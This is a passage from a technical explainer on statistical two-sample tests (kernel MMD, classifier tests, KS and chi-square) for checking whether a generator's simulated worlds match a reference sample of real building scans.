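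### Choosing the bandwidth

In the last column of the table, with h = 2, the actual samples have the highest score. Four of the 20 relabellings have that score, so the p-value falls from 0.4 to 0.2. No bandwidth can give a lower p-value on these six homes, because the score stays the same when the two three-room homes are exchanged or the names of the samples are swapped.

If the bandwidth h is very small, every pair of different worlds scores close to 0, and the test detects little except near-duplicates. If h is very large, every pair scores close to 1, and the test detects mostly differences in means. The most common rule is the median heuristic, which sets h to the median distance between all pairs in the pooled sample. For the six homes that distance is 2, the bandwidth used in the last column. The rule does not use the labels, so the permutation test remains valid.

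Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, write that researchers have a limited understanding of why the median heuristic works, and that it performs poorly when P and Q differ at a scale far from the median distance. This could easily happen with a mix of sites. Suppose a typical home and a typical warehouse lie 20 units apart in an embedding, while a warehouse with narrow aisles lies 1 unit from the same warehouse with wide aisles. If the median distance is 20, the two warehouses have a similarity of 0.999, and the test has little chance of detecting that every aisle is too narrow. With a bandwidth of 1, their similarity would be 0.61.

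Designers can also learn the kernel from data. They set aside part of both samples, choose the kernel that maximises an estimate of the test's power on that part, and run the test on the rest. Liu and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 with deep kernels, which first pass each item through a neural network, so training can also learn which features matter. The split is necessary because a kernel fitted to the same worlds it later tests would pick up chance differences between the samples. However, a company that uses half of its 500 scans to learn the kernel has only 250 left for the test, and Chatterjee and Bhattacharya warn that splitting can reduce power when samples are small.

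Another option is to test several bandwidths using all the data. Running ten tests at the 0.05 threshold and rejecting if any test rejects would raise the Type I error to about 40% if the tests were independent. MMDAgg, which Schrab and colleagues published in 2023, runs one test per kernel and tightens the individual thresholds so that the whole procedure has a Type I error of at most 5%.

Chatterjee and Bhattacharya instead merge the estimates into one statistic, vᵀS⁻¹v, where v is the vector of squared MMD estimates from r kernels and S is their estimated covariance matrix when P and Q are equal. Multiplying by S⁻¹ puts the kernels on a common scale and accounts for the overlap between them. In simulations, this test outperformed single-kernel tests with the median bandwidth over a range of differences and dimensions. On images of handwritten digits with added noise, it could still tell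 digits apart at noise levels where single-kernel tests failed. Small bandwidths respond to local differences and large ones to global differences, so designers who do not know which kind their generator has will usually want to combine them.

The choice of kernels still matters. In *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025) tried several combinations on ten-dimensional samples that differed in overall spread. Combining kernels could raise power considerably, but a mixture of Gaussian and Laplace kernels at the median bandwidth did not raise it as much as some others.

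### Why power falls in high dimensions

Chatterjee and Bhattacharya say that kernel tests often perform poorly on high-dimensional data, and *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High Dimensions* (2014) is about this loss of power. The simplest kernel illustrates one reason. If k(x, y) is the dot product of two descriptions, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the two mean vectors.

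Suppose each description contains D independent features with standard deviation 1, and the generator shifts one of them by 0.3. The squared MMD is then 0.3² = 0.09 for every D. With n worlds in each sample and no true difference, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 2√(2D)/n. For 500 worlds in each sample, this is 0.018 with 10 features and 0.256 with 2,048 features, the length of an Inception embedding. At the 0.05 threshold, a test would detect the shift more than 90% of the time with 10 features and only about 10% of the time with 2,048.

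The Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth loses power in much the same way. With so many independent features, nearly all pairs of worlds are about the same distance apart, and the exponential curve is almost a straight line over so narrow a range. The loss depends on how the difference is spread across features. If all 2,048 features shifted by 0.3, the squared MMD with a linear kernel would be 184 and the test would hardly ever miss the shift. High dimension does the most harm when a defect affects a few features and the rest add only noise, as might happen with a change in aisle width in an embedding that mostly records surfaces and colours. Ten measured features that the designers care about can therefore give a more powerful test than a long embedding.

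MMD can also miss differences in variety. Suppose the generated worlds have the same centre as the reference worlds but are more spread out. Average similarity is then low within the generated sample, high within the reference sample, and somewhere in the middle between the two samples. The three-term formula adds the two within-sample averages and subtracts twice the between-sample average, so most of the difference cancels.

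Song and Chen (2021), in *A Fast and Effective Large-Scale Two-Sample Test Based on Kernels*, designed a test to avoid this cancellation. One statistic adds the two within-sample similarities, weighted by sample size, and another subtracts one from the other. The sum tends to react to shifts in location and the difference to changes in spread. The test rejects if either is extreme enough after a correction for testing twice. Song and Chen simulated Gaussian samples of 10,000 observations each that differed in a single feature, which had either a shifted mean or twice the variance, and they increased the number of features. An MMD test that works on blocks of data had low power against the change in variance. Two other fast kernel tests lost power quickly as features were added, one of them mainly when the variance had changed. Song and Chen's test generally had the highest power. The change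 in variance is relevant to generators because a common worry is that their worlds vary less than the intended ones.

### The cost of comparing every pair

The MMD estimator uses a kernel score for every pair of worlds, so the computation grows with the square of the sample size. With 500 worlds in each sample, there are 499,500 pairs. With 45,000 in each, there are about 4 billion, and a full matrix of scores at eight bytes each would take 65 gigabytes. A permutation test can reuse the matrix but has to add up its entries again for every shuffle.

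The fastest way to estimate MMD uses each world only once. *B-tests* (2013) describes this estimate as a running average over independent pairs from P and Q, with computing time proportional to the sample size. It ignores most of the available comparisons, and Song and Chen note that its high variance leads to low power. *B-tests* proposes a compromise that divides the samples into blocks, computes MMD inside each block and averages the results. The average of many independent blocks is approximately normal, so the test can take its threshold from a standard normal table instead of shuffling the samples.

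Song and Chen's test also works on blocks. With 10,000 observations in each sample and 100 features, it took 0.27 seconds, against 4.4 seconds for the block test with MMD. Part of that gap arises because Song and Chen searched for a bandwidth for the block test but used the median heuristic for their own. Their test also accepts samples of unequal size. A company with 500 scans and 4,500 generated worlds would get 50 blocks, each with 10 scans and 90 generated worlds.

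A more recent method, from *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues, 2026), keeps all the worlds but compares them only with a small set of ℓ landmarks picked from the pooled sample. A matrix calculation turns each world's kernel scores against the landmarks into a list of ℓ numbers. The test statistic is the distance between the average list of the reference worlds and the average list of the generated ones. This is a Nyström approximation, which replaces the full table of similarities with a smaller one. For 90,000 worlds and 300 landmarks, it takes 27 million kernel scores instead of 4 billion. One pass over the data computes the statistic for the actual labels and all the shuffles.

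The landmarks have to come from the pooled sample. If designers picked some from the reference worlds and others from the generated worlds, the choice would depend on the labels, and the proof that the Type I error equals the chosen level would no longer apply. Chatalic and colleagues also prove that, with enough landmarks, the smallest MMD their test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the fastest rate any test can achieve, where n is the size of the smaller sample.

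The experiments with the Nyström test resemble checking the mix of tasks in generated worlds. In simulated particle collisions, the reference sample contained only background events, while the other sample was a mixture with 5% or 20% signal events. For the same computing time, the Nyström test had about the same power as a method that approximates the kernel with random features, and more power than one that first compresses each sample to a few representative points. On samples small enough for the exact MMD test, the Nyström test had no visible loss of power. In 1,000 runs comparing samples from the same Gaussian distribution, it rejected 4.4% of the time at the 0.05 threshold. A company with tens of thousands of generated worlds could use such a test without discarding any of them.

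Chatterjee and Ramdas remove the shuffles but keep the comparison of all pairs. Their martingale MMD test puts the data in order as pairs, each with one reference world xᵢ and one generated world yᵢ. For each new pair, the test uses the earlier pairs to estimate which function best separates the two samples, and then measures the gap that this function shows between xᵢ and yᵢ. The statistic is the average of these gaps,

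T = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/i) Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ [k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ)],

where i runs from 2 to n. If P and Q are equal, no function learned from earlier pairs can predict the sign of the next gap, so the gaps average out around zero. Dividing T by an estimate of its standard deviation gives a number that follows the standard normal distribution in large samples, and the test rejects at the 0.05 threshold when it exceeds 1.645. The room counts, taken as the pairs (1, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 5) with h = 1, give 0.84, though three pairs are far too few for the normal approximation.

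Chatterjee and Ramdas compared their martingale test with an MMD test that used 200 permutations. On simulated data with 10 to 100 features, five of which had shifted means, the martingale test had slightly less power than the permutation test and more than the linear and block tests. They also compared sets of handwritten digits, such as images of 2, 4, 8 and 9 against images of 3, 4, 7 and 9, with 100 images in each sample. As they added digits that both sets shared, every fast test lost power, but the martingale test lost it more slowly than the linear and block tests. Comparing mixes of sites that differ in only a few categories is a similar problem.

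The test saves computation by running the calculation once instead of 201 times, but the computation for that run still grows with the square of the sample size. The test also needs equal numbers of worlds in both samples, and its result depends on the order of the pairs, so designers should fix a random order before they look at any scores. The theory does not cover bandwidths that depend on the data, such as those set by the median heuristic, although the test statistic still followed the expected normal distribution in simulations with that heuristic.

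### Narrow differences

Smooth functions are poor at detecting some defects. Suppose a generator has the intended mix except that 5% of its worlds are almost identical copies of one warehouse. The copies occupy a tiny region of the description space, and a smooth function that is high on them must also be high on the warehouses around them, so the gap between averages is small.

An f-divergence instead measures such a difference through the density ratio r(x), which is how many times more common a world x is under P than under Q. It averages a convex function of this ratio over Q. The χ² divergence, for instance, is the average of (r(x) − 1)², which can be large even when the ratio is extreme only in a small region. The ratio is hard to estimate from samples. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) estimate it with kernels and add a penalty that keeps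 the estimate stable. They estimate the ratio on one part of the data, compute the divergence on another, and set the threshold with a permutation test. They also test DrMMD, a regularised χ² divergence that is equivalent to MMD with a modified kernel, and KALE, a regularised Kullback–Leibler divergence.

MMD had the highest power against smooth ripples on a uniform distribution, but not on a benchmark from particle physics, in which a smoothly falling energy spectrum has a bump only 0.01 wide. Ribero and colleagues drew 1,000 observations from each distribution and varied the height of the bump. MMD had low power when the bump was small. DrMMD had higher power than the other individual tests at every height, reaching 0.96. KALE did well on small bumps but stopped improving as the bumps grew.

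Ribero and colleagues conclude that no single test is best in every case. Their combined test, f-Agg, applies the method of MMDAgg to several divergences at once, and on the smooth ripples it came second only to MMD. A designer who doesn't know what is wrong with a generator therefore has good reason to combine different distances as well as different bandwidths. The gain is in power rather than speed, and a company with few reference worlds may benefit less because the test uses part of the data to estimate the ratio.

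### Kernel Inception Distance

Researchers who evaluate image generators often use MMD without running a test. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) introduced, is the unbiased estimate of squared MMD on the same 2,048 Inception features that FID uses. Its kernel is a polynomial,

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³,

where d is the number of features. This kernel has no bandwidth to choose, and because the estimate is unbiased, KID is easier than FID to compare between samples of different sizes.

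The polynomial limits what the score can detect. With a single feature, (xy + 1)³ = 1 + 3xy + 3x²y² + x³y³, and inserting this into the three-term formula gives

MMD² = 3(Δm₁)² + 3(Δm₂)² + (Δm₃)²,

where Δm₁, Δm₂ and Δm₃ are the differences between P and Q in the averages of x, x² and x³. These averages are the first three moments. If they agree, the squared MMD is zero, however different the distributions are in other respects. The kernel is therefore not characteristic. Gretton and colleagues give the corresponding example for a polynomial of degree two, which cannot separate distributions with the same mean and variance but different kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are.

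In the brightness example where the Fréchet distance was zero, the averages of x³ differ by about 0.016, so the cubic kernel gives a squared MMD of about 0.0002. Suppose instead that the designers want three quarters of the worlds at brightness 0.5, one eighth at 0.3 and one eighth at 0.7, and the generator makes half at 0.4 and half at 0.6. Both distributions are symmetric with mean 0.5 and variance 0.01, so their first three moments agree. The cubic kernel then gives a squared MMD of exactly zero, and a test that uses it cannot detect, with any number of samples, that the generator never makes the darkest or brightest worlds. For the same two distributions, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.1 gives a squared MMD of 0.148.

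On thousands of features, the cubic kernel also compares averages of products of up to three features, so two distributions are much less likely to match on everything it measures. KID is still reasonable for ranking generators by appearance, and a permutation test can turn it into a two-sample test. A designer who needs to detect any departure from the intended mix should use a characteristic kernel.

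KID alone also gives no error rate for the ranking. Ribero and colleagues get one from a three-sample MMD test, which compares two distributions by how close each is to a third. They apply it to machine unlearning, where developers try to remove the influence of some training data from a model. An ordinary MMD test rejected equality in every run, even between two models that had both been retrained from scratch without that data and differed only in training settings. The three-sample test never flagged the retrained models. A developer could use the same test to check whether a new version of a world generator is further from the reference sample than the old version, without requiring either to match it exactly.

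## Classifier two-sample tests

A kernel test compares worlds using a similarity measure that the designers choose in advance or tune on part of the data. A classifier two-sample test (C2ST) instead trains a classifier to label worlds as "reference" or "generated", then measures its accuracy on worlds held out from training. If P and Q are equal, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy, so a result well above 50% is evidence that they differ. Friedman turned two-sample testing into a classification problem in 2003, and *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analysed the version that later papers treat as standard.

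### The basic procedure

Suppose the robot company has 500 scans of customers' buildings and 500 generated worlds, and describes all of them in the same way. The test takes five steps:

1. Label every scan 0 and every generated world 1, and pool the two samples.
2. Shuffle the pool and set aside part of it, say 400 of the 1,000 worlds.
3. Train a classifier on the other 600 to estimate the probability that a world is generated.
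4. Label each held-out world "generated" if its estimated probability exceeds 1/2, and calculate the share of correct labels.
5. Calculate how likely an accuracy at least this high would be if P and Q were equal.

If P = Q, a world's description contains no information about which sample it came from, so each predicted label is right with probability 1/2. The number of correct labels among n held-out worlds then follows a binomial distribution, and for large n the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). Suppose the classifier labels 56% of the 400 held-out worlds correctly. The standard deviation is 1/(2√400) = 0.025, so the accuracy is (0.56 − 0.50)/0.025 = 2.4 standard deviations above chance, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.008. At the 0.05 threshold, the company can reject the null hypothesis if the accuracy exceeds about 54.1%. With 100 held-out worlds,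 it would need more than 58%.

The company has to score the classifier on worlds it wasn't trained on, because a flexible model can memorise its training data and label all of it correctly even when P = Q. If the company takes 20 pictures of each building and splits them at random, the classifier may still label a held-out picture correctly because it learned to recognise that building in training. The company should therefore keep all pictures of a building on the same side of the split.

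Scans used to train the generator are also a poor reference sample, because a generator that copies them could pass. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest running the test against both the training data and data held out from training. A generator that does not overfit should give similar results on both.

The p-value accounts for the limited number of held-out worlds but treats the classifier as fixed. A second training run with different starting weights would give a somewhat different accuracy. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) analyses these two sources of variation separately. The limited test set contributes a variance of at most 1/(4n), and repeated training runs show how much the accuracy varies between runs. If the company trained ten classifiers and reported only the one with the best held-out accuracy, the Type I error would rise above 5%.

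### How much accuracy to expect

With equal numbers of samples from P and Q, the best possible classifier has accuracy 1/2 + TV/2. Here TV is the total variation distance, which is the widest gap that any group of worlds shows between its probability under P and its probability under Q.

Suppose the generator makes 55% homes, 35% offices and 10% warehouses instead of 50%, 30% and 20%, and otherwise matches P. The probabilities differ most for warehouses, so the distance is 0.1 and the best possible accuracy is 55%. A classifier achieves this by labelling every warehouse "reference" and everything else "generated", which is right for 20% of the reference worlds and 90% of the generated ones. The generator makes only half the intended share of warehouses, yet even the best classifier is only slightly more accurate than guessing. Accuracy may therefore be close to 50% even when the difference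 matters a great deal, or only because the classifier is weak.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power at the 0.05 threshold is

Φ((ε√n − 1.645/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the missing warehouses, ε is at most 0.05, so the power is about 64% with 400 held-out worlds and 94% with 1,000.

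The company has to split a fixed number of worlds between training and testing. More training worlds tend to raise ε, and more held-out worlds raise n. Simple classifiers need less training data but miss complicated patterns. In the experiments of Lopez-Paz and Oquab, more flexible classifiers did not do significantly better than a network with one hidden layer of 20 units. At a threshold of 0.01, this network detected the difference between conference papers on different subjects in every trial for five pairs of subjects. An MMD test that compared all pairs of papers detected it in 87.6% to 100% of trials. On photographs of facial expressions, the MMD test detected the difference in 100% of trials and the network in 99.7%.

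### Getting more power from the same worlds

According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero, 2022), the standard test cannot use the whole sample to compute its statistic, and it loses power because accuracy is a count of right and wrong answers. Several variants address one or both problems.

The simplest change is to calculate the error separately for each sample. The variance 1/(4n) is an upper limit, reached when a classifier uses both labels equally often. The warehouse classifier labels about 85% of worlds "generated", so its accuracy varies less from one test set to the next. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (Hediger, Michel and Näf, 2019) averages the error rates on the reference and generated worlds and estimates the variance from those two rates. With 200 held-out worlds of each kind, this lowers the standard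 deviation from 0.025 to about 0.018 and raises the power to detect the missing warehouses from 64% to about 88%.

#### Probabilities and ranks

Accuracy treats a generated world with an estimated probability of 0.51 the same as one with 0.99. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, use the probabilities themselves. Let p(x) be the probability that a world x comes from the reference sample, and let π be the share of reference worlds in the pool. By Bayes' theorem,

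r(x) = ((1 − π)/π) × p(x)/(1 − p(x)),

where r(x) is again the density ratio. A classifier that outputs probabilities therefore also estimates the ratio that f-divergence tests need. Cai and colleagues take the average of log r(x) over the reference worlds as their statistic.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains the gain in power. Among tests with the same Type I error, none has more power than the one that uses the true density ratio. Cai and colleagues' statistic approaches this ideal if the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones for every possible world, which they admit is a strong and somewhat artificial condition. Their test sets its threshold with permutations, so the company would have to retrain the classifier for every shuffle.

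Cai and colleagues compared the tests on samples of 100 observations with 100 features. The probability test had more power than the accuracy test with the same type of classifier, whether the difference in means was in one feature or spread over all of them. MMD was among the best tests in both cases. When only the correlations between features differed, the most powerful test was the probability test with a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups.

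A test can also use only the order of the classifier's scores. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, calculate how often a random item from one sample scores higher than a random item from the other. This frequency, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is 0.5 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one. Chen and Lei use it to check whether a classifier's predictions match real outcomes, but it works for any two samples, requires no cutoff, and does not depend on the ratio of the sample sizes.

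#### Using every world for both training and testing

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random draw from the data. Each world is missing from about a third of the draws. Hediger and colleagues classify each world with only the trees that did not train on it, so every world is used for both training and testing. The resulting classification errors are dependent in a complicated way, so they set the threshold with a permutation test. In a small example with 300 observations per sample and five features, the samples differed only in a correlation of 0.8 between two features, and the test gave a p-value of 0.0099, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles.

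Hediger and colleagues recommend their random forest test when individual features differ, even if only a few do, and kernel tests such as MMD when the difference lies mostly in how features depend on each other. If the generator makes its aisles too narrow, only one feature changes, so a forest is a good choice. If it makes the right share of dark worlds but all of them are warehouses, the dependence between lighting and site changes, and a kernel test may have more power.

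Cross-fitting does something similar for any classifier. The company could divide 1,000 worlds into five groups of 200, train on four groups, score the fifth, and repeat until it has scored every group once. With a true accuracy of 55%, a test on half the worlds has a power of about 72%, while a test on all 1,000 would have about 94% if the scores were independent. They are not quite independent, because the five classifiers share much of their training data. Chen and Lei believe they are the first to use cross-fitting in classifier two-sample tests. They prove that the normal approximation still holds for large samples if the classifier is stable, meaning roughly that replacing one training item changes it very little.

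Evidence on how much cross-fitting helps comes from related problems. *MATCH* (2026) proves that it gives strictly higher power against small differences in tests of conditional hypotheses, such as whether two worlds respond to actions in the same way. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) uses it in a classifier test for such hypotheses. In *T-Cal* (2022), which tests whether predicted probabilities are reliable, cross-fitting did not significantly improve power.

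Álvarez-Ayllón and colleagues avoid the split by leaving the labels out of training. They fit a self-organizing map, a grid of cells that places similar items close together, to the pooled sample, then use a chi-square test to compare how many items from each sample fall into each cell. On one set of astronomical data, this test and a nearest-neighbour test, both of which use every observation, reached low error rates as the sample grew, while two standard classifier tests kept missing the difference. The result can depend on the grid size, and the test needs enough items to fill the cells. It needed more data than several other tests when two simulated samples differed only in their covariances.

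### A classifier as a learned kernel

A classifier test is also an MMD test with a particular learned kernel. Let s(x) be 1 if the trained classifier labels a world "generated" and 0 otherwise, and define the kernel k(x, y) = s(x)s(y). Inserting it into the three-term formula for squared MMD gives

MMD² = (E_P[s(x)])² + (E_Q[s(y)])² − 2E_P[s(x)]E_Q[s(y)] = (E_Q[s(y)] − E_P[s(x)])².

Let s be the classifier's prediction, 1 for Q and 0 for P. With equal numbers of samples from P and Q, its accuracy is 1/2 + (E_Q[s(y)] − E_P[s(x)])/2. If the classifier does better than chance, the MMD with kernel s(x)s(y) is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 56% corresponds to an MMD of 0.12. Replacing s with the classifier's estimated probability gives a kernel that keeps more of the information in its output.

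The classifier replaces the witness function, but the designers train it on one part of the data and measure the gap on the other. The classifier's kernel reduces each world to a single number, whereas a learned Gaussian kernel can compare worlds on several features at once. Both methods need separate data for training and testing.

### Few reference worlds and many generated ones

The robot company has only 500 scans but can easily generate more worlds, so it might compare the scans with 4,500 generated worlds. A classifier that labels everything "generated" would then be right 90% of the time, which would look like overwhelming evidence against a null hypothesis of 50% accuracy. Averaging the error rates on the two samples solves this problem. The classifier's error rate is 100% on the scans and 0% on the generated worlds, so the average is 50%.

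However, the classifier itself may still miss a difference. With the warehouse shares from before, the pool contains 100 reference warehouses and 450 generated ones, so even a warehouse drawn from the pool has an 82% chance of being generated. The most accurate classifier therefore labels every world "generated", and the test can't detect the missing warehouses. Hediger and colleagues prove that, when the samples differ in size, no test that uses only the most accurate classifier's labels is certain to find every difference, however much data there is.

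They solve the problem by moving the cutoff from 1/2 to the reference sample's share of the pool. Scans make up 10% of the pool, so the classifier should label a world "reference" if its probability of being a scan exceeds 10%. The probability is 18% for a warehouse and about 9% for a home or an office, so the classifier now labels only the warehouses "reference". Its average error over the two classes falls to 45%.

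Zhou and Yu (2026), in *From Imbalance to Evidence*, propose a design for severe imbalance that trains only on balanced data. For the robot company it would work as follows:

1. Split both samples in half, which gives 250 scans and 2,250 generated worlds for training and the same numbers for testing.
2. Divide the generated training worlds into nine blocks of 250. Train one classifier on each block together with the 250 training scans.
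3. Score all nine classifiers on the whole test half, using the average of the two error rates, and calculate nine p-values.
4. Merge the nine p-values into one.
5. Swap the training and test halves, repeat steps 2 to 4, and combine the two results. The final p-value is three times the smaller one or 1.5 times the larger one, whichever is lower.

If the two halves give 0.01 and 0.20, for example, the final p-value is 0.03. Nine p-values that share scans and test worlds are not independent, so the company can't combine them as if they came from nine separate experiments. Zhou and Yu prove that these p-values are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, and combine them with a rule that is valid for exchangeable p-values.

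The company would train 18 classifiers, or 180 if it had 45,000 generated worlds. To reduce computation, Zhou and Yu train one deep network on each training half, freeze everything except its last layer, and refit only that layer for each block.

They tested the method on graphs of Bitcoin transactions, comparing a small sample of suspicious graphs with a large sample of legitimate ones. The table gives the power at the 0.05 threshold over 1,000 repetitions. Weighted training counts errors on the smaller sample more heavily, and oversampling duplicates items in that sample.

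| Suspicious and legitimate graphs | MMD for graphs | Standard classifier test | Weighted training | Oversampling | Blocks with swapped halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 400 | 29.7% | 16.0% | 38.2% | 30.4% | 44.4% |
| 100 and 9,900 | 38.8% | 1.6% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 91.2% |
| 200 and 400 | 55.6% | 35.5% | 62.3% | 52.1% | 81.3% |
| 200 and 9,900 | 81.1% | 22.5% | 81.9% | 94.9% | 100.0% |

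Adding 9,500 legitimate graphs cut the power of the standard test from 16.0% to 1.6%, but raised the power of the block design from 44.4% to 91.2%. A company with a few hundred layout graphs from real buildings is in a similar position, although transaction graphs are much smaller and simpler than building graphs.

In simulations with 200 numerical features, MMD did better than the block design for some differences when the features were strongly correlated and many of them shifted. The block design's Type I error also rose to about 7%, above the intended 5%, when one sample had 100 observations and the other had 19,900. Zhou and Yu's comparison does not include a moved cutoff or an AUC statistic, which take less computation. It does include weighted training, which has much the same purpose as the moved cutoff.

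### When a classifier detects the renderer

A classifier can use any difference between the samples to tell them apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained many generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make images by competing against a classifier, on photographs of bedrooms and faces. They then compared the generated images with real photographs, pixel by pixel. The tests separated the two almost perfectly for every GAN, whether its images looked good or bad, because faint checkerboard patterns in the generated images were enough to identify them.

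The same thing could easily happen with worlds, for instance through the camera noise in the company's scans. The rejection would be correct, but the designers would learn nothing from it about their warehouses, and every version of the generator would look equally bad.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab responded by describing each picture with features from ResNet-34, a network trained on natural photographs. They considered the resulting ranking of GANs useful for choosing between them, though they acknowledged that it was hard to assess objectively. The problem persists with newer features and generators. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) trained a classifier on features from V-JEPA, a video model, and it separated real images from the output of modern generators with very high confidence. The paper computed accuracy within each image category and then averaged it, so a different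 mix of categories cannot explain the result. However, models' error rates on real and synthetic images were somewhat predictive of each other, so data that a classifier can easily identify may still be useful.

Designers can use the same within-category calculation to diagnose why the samples differ. If a classifier separates scanned homes from generated homes as easily as it separates the full samples, the difference lies in how homes look or are laid out, not in the share of homes.

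Designers can also remove the artefact before they train the classifier. Every remedy removes some real differences as well.

| Remedy | What it removes | What the test can no longer detect |
|---|---|---|
| Draw both samples with the same renderer | Camera noise and differences in materials or lighting style | Faults in the generator's own textures and lighting |
| Record both with the same resolution, frame rate and video codec | Traces of the recording process | Details that compression destroys, such as small objects |
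| Use task-level features, such as site, aisle width or the abilities an agent needs | Everything about appearance | Any property that is not on the list |
| Mask parts of the description, such as textures or object names | Known artefacts in those parts | Everything else in the masked parts |

Rendering both samples with the same renderer is the most thorough way to equalise their appearance, but it requires geometry for both. The company can import scans into its simulator, though holes in the scanned surfaces may introduce a new artefact. Developers whose learned generator outputs only video would first have to reconstruct each world in three dimensions. Encoding both samples with the same codec takes little effort and is worth doing in any case, but it does not remove patterns that the generator leaves in the picture.

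Task-level features suit designers who want to check the mix of tasks, but measurement errors can differ between the two samples. If a judge model that labels worlds misses dim corners more often in scans than in generated worlds, the classifier will pick up the difference in errors. Masking an artefact works only if the designers know where it is.

### Scene classification accuracy

Researchers who generate indoor scenes already report the accuracy of such a classifier as a standard score, called scene classification accuracy. They train the classifier to separate generated rooms from rooms in a reference dataset, and the ideal score is 50%. *SemLayoutDiff* (Sun, Goel and Chang, 2025) uses this score to compare its own generator with two earlier ones, DiffuScene and MiDiffusion. All three learn from bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms in 3D-FRONT, a collection of designed interiors.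 Each generator proposes a layout of object categories, sizes and positions, and software then fills the layout with matching 3D models from a catalogue.

| Input to the generator | DiffuScene | MiDiffusion | SemLayoutDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room type only | 99.75% | 97.35% | 96.76% |
| Room type and floor shape | 94.43% | 97.27% | 89.83% |
| Room type, floor, doors and windows | 95.02% | 95.28% | 86.96% |

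All of these generators are far from the ideal. An accuracy of 87% with equal samples means the total variation distance between the two sets of pictures is at least about 0.74, so a test of equality would reject with even a few rooms. Researchers use the score to rank generators, and the published table has no p-values or error bars.

Poor layouts are only part of the reason for the high accuracies. DiffuScene and MiDiffusion cannot generate a room's shape, so when they are given only a room type, Sun and colleagues draw the generated scenes on a square floor. A classifier could identify many of these scenes by the floor alone, and its accuracy for DiffuScene falls by five percentage points when DiffuScene is given the real floor shape.

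The catalogue could cause a similar problem. The software picks objects by category and size, so it may use some 3D models more or less often than the designers of the reference rooms did. If the pictures showed the textures of the models, a classifier could recognise a generated room by which chair models it contains, even if the room is well arranged.

Sun and colleagues show that the way researchers render the rooms strongly affects the common scores. They recommend top-down images in which each type of object has a fixed colour, similar types have similar colours, and the floor is visible. This is a form of masking, since it hides the textures of individual models. As a result, the score no longer measures the realism of materials or lighting, and scores from papers with different rendering conventions are not comparable.

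Even with these pictures, two generators can have similar classifier accuracy when one is closer to the intended mix of furniture. When the generators receive the floor, doors and windows, DiffuScene and MiDiffusion have almost the same accuracy, 95.02% and 95.28%. The same table also reports how far the frequencies of object categories diverge from those in the reference rooms, where lower is better. DiffuScene scores 20.42 and MiDiffusion 36.97, so DiffuScene reproduces the mix much better.

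## Testing separate features and finding where the difference lies

When a test rejects, the robot company learns that its generated worlds do not match the scans, but it cannot repair the generator until it knows how they differ. The simplest way to find out is to test each recorded feature separately, so that a rejection shows which feature differs.

### One test per feature

For a numerical feature such as aisle width, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. At each width, it compares the share of reference worlds at or below that width with the same share among the generated worlds. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose 20% of 100 scanned warehouses have aisles of 80 cm or less, against 45% of 100 generated ones, and the gap is smaller at every other width. Then D is 0.25 and the p-value is about 0.004. The location of the widest gap also shows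 the designers that narrow aisles are too common.

For a categorical feature such as site, a chi-square test compares the counts in the two samples. It works like the earlier check against stated frequencies, except that the expected count in each cell is the category's total in the pool multiplied by the sample's share of the pool. With C categories, the p-value comes from the chi-square distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom.

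A company that records 40 features runs 40 tests. If P and Q are equal and the features are independent, at least one test will reject at the 0.05 threshold 87% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value below 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The aisle widths, with a p-value of 0.004, no longer count as a finding. With 100 warehouses in each sample, D would have to reach 0.27 instead of 0.19 for a test to reject.

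Bonferroni is valid however the features depend on each other, but it is stricter than necessary when they are correlated, as floor area, number of rooms and number of doors are. The company can recover some power with a permutation test that shuffles whole worlds between the two samples, keeping each world's 40 features together, and records the smallest of the 40 p-values in each shuffle. A feature counts as different if its p-value is below the 5th percentile of those minima.

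Some columns don't belong in the comparison. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, planted changes in a 137.5-million-row table from an online shop and tried to detect them with several tests. KS with a Bonferroni correction rejected everywhere, even in stretches of data they had not changed. They attribute this to columns that act as identifiers, combined with samples taken from different positions in the table. In generated worlds, the equivalent columns are random seeds, file numbers and creation dates.

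### Correct features in the wrong combination

Tests on single features cannot detect an error in how features combine. For example, if the robot company wants 10% of each type of site to be dark, separate tests on site type and darkness would miss the error in the earlier generator, which gets the shares of sites and of dark worlds right but makes every dark world a warehouse.

| Kind of world | Intended | Generated | Intended minus generated |
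|---|---|---|---|
| Lit home | 45% | 50% | −5 points |
| Lit office | 27% | 30% | −3 points |
| Lit warehouse | 18% | 10% | +8 points |
| Dark home | 5% | 0% | +5 points |
| Dark office | 3% | 0% | +3 points |
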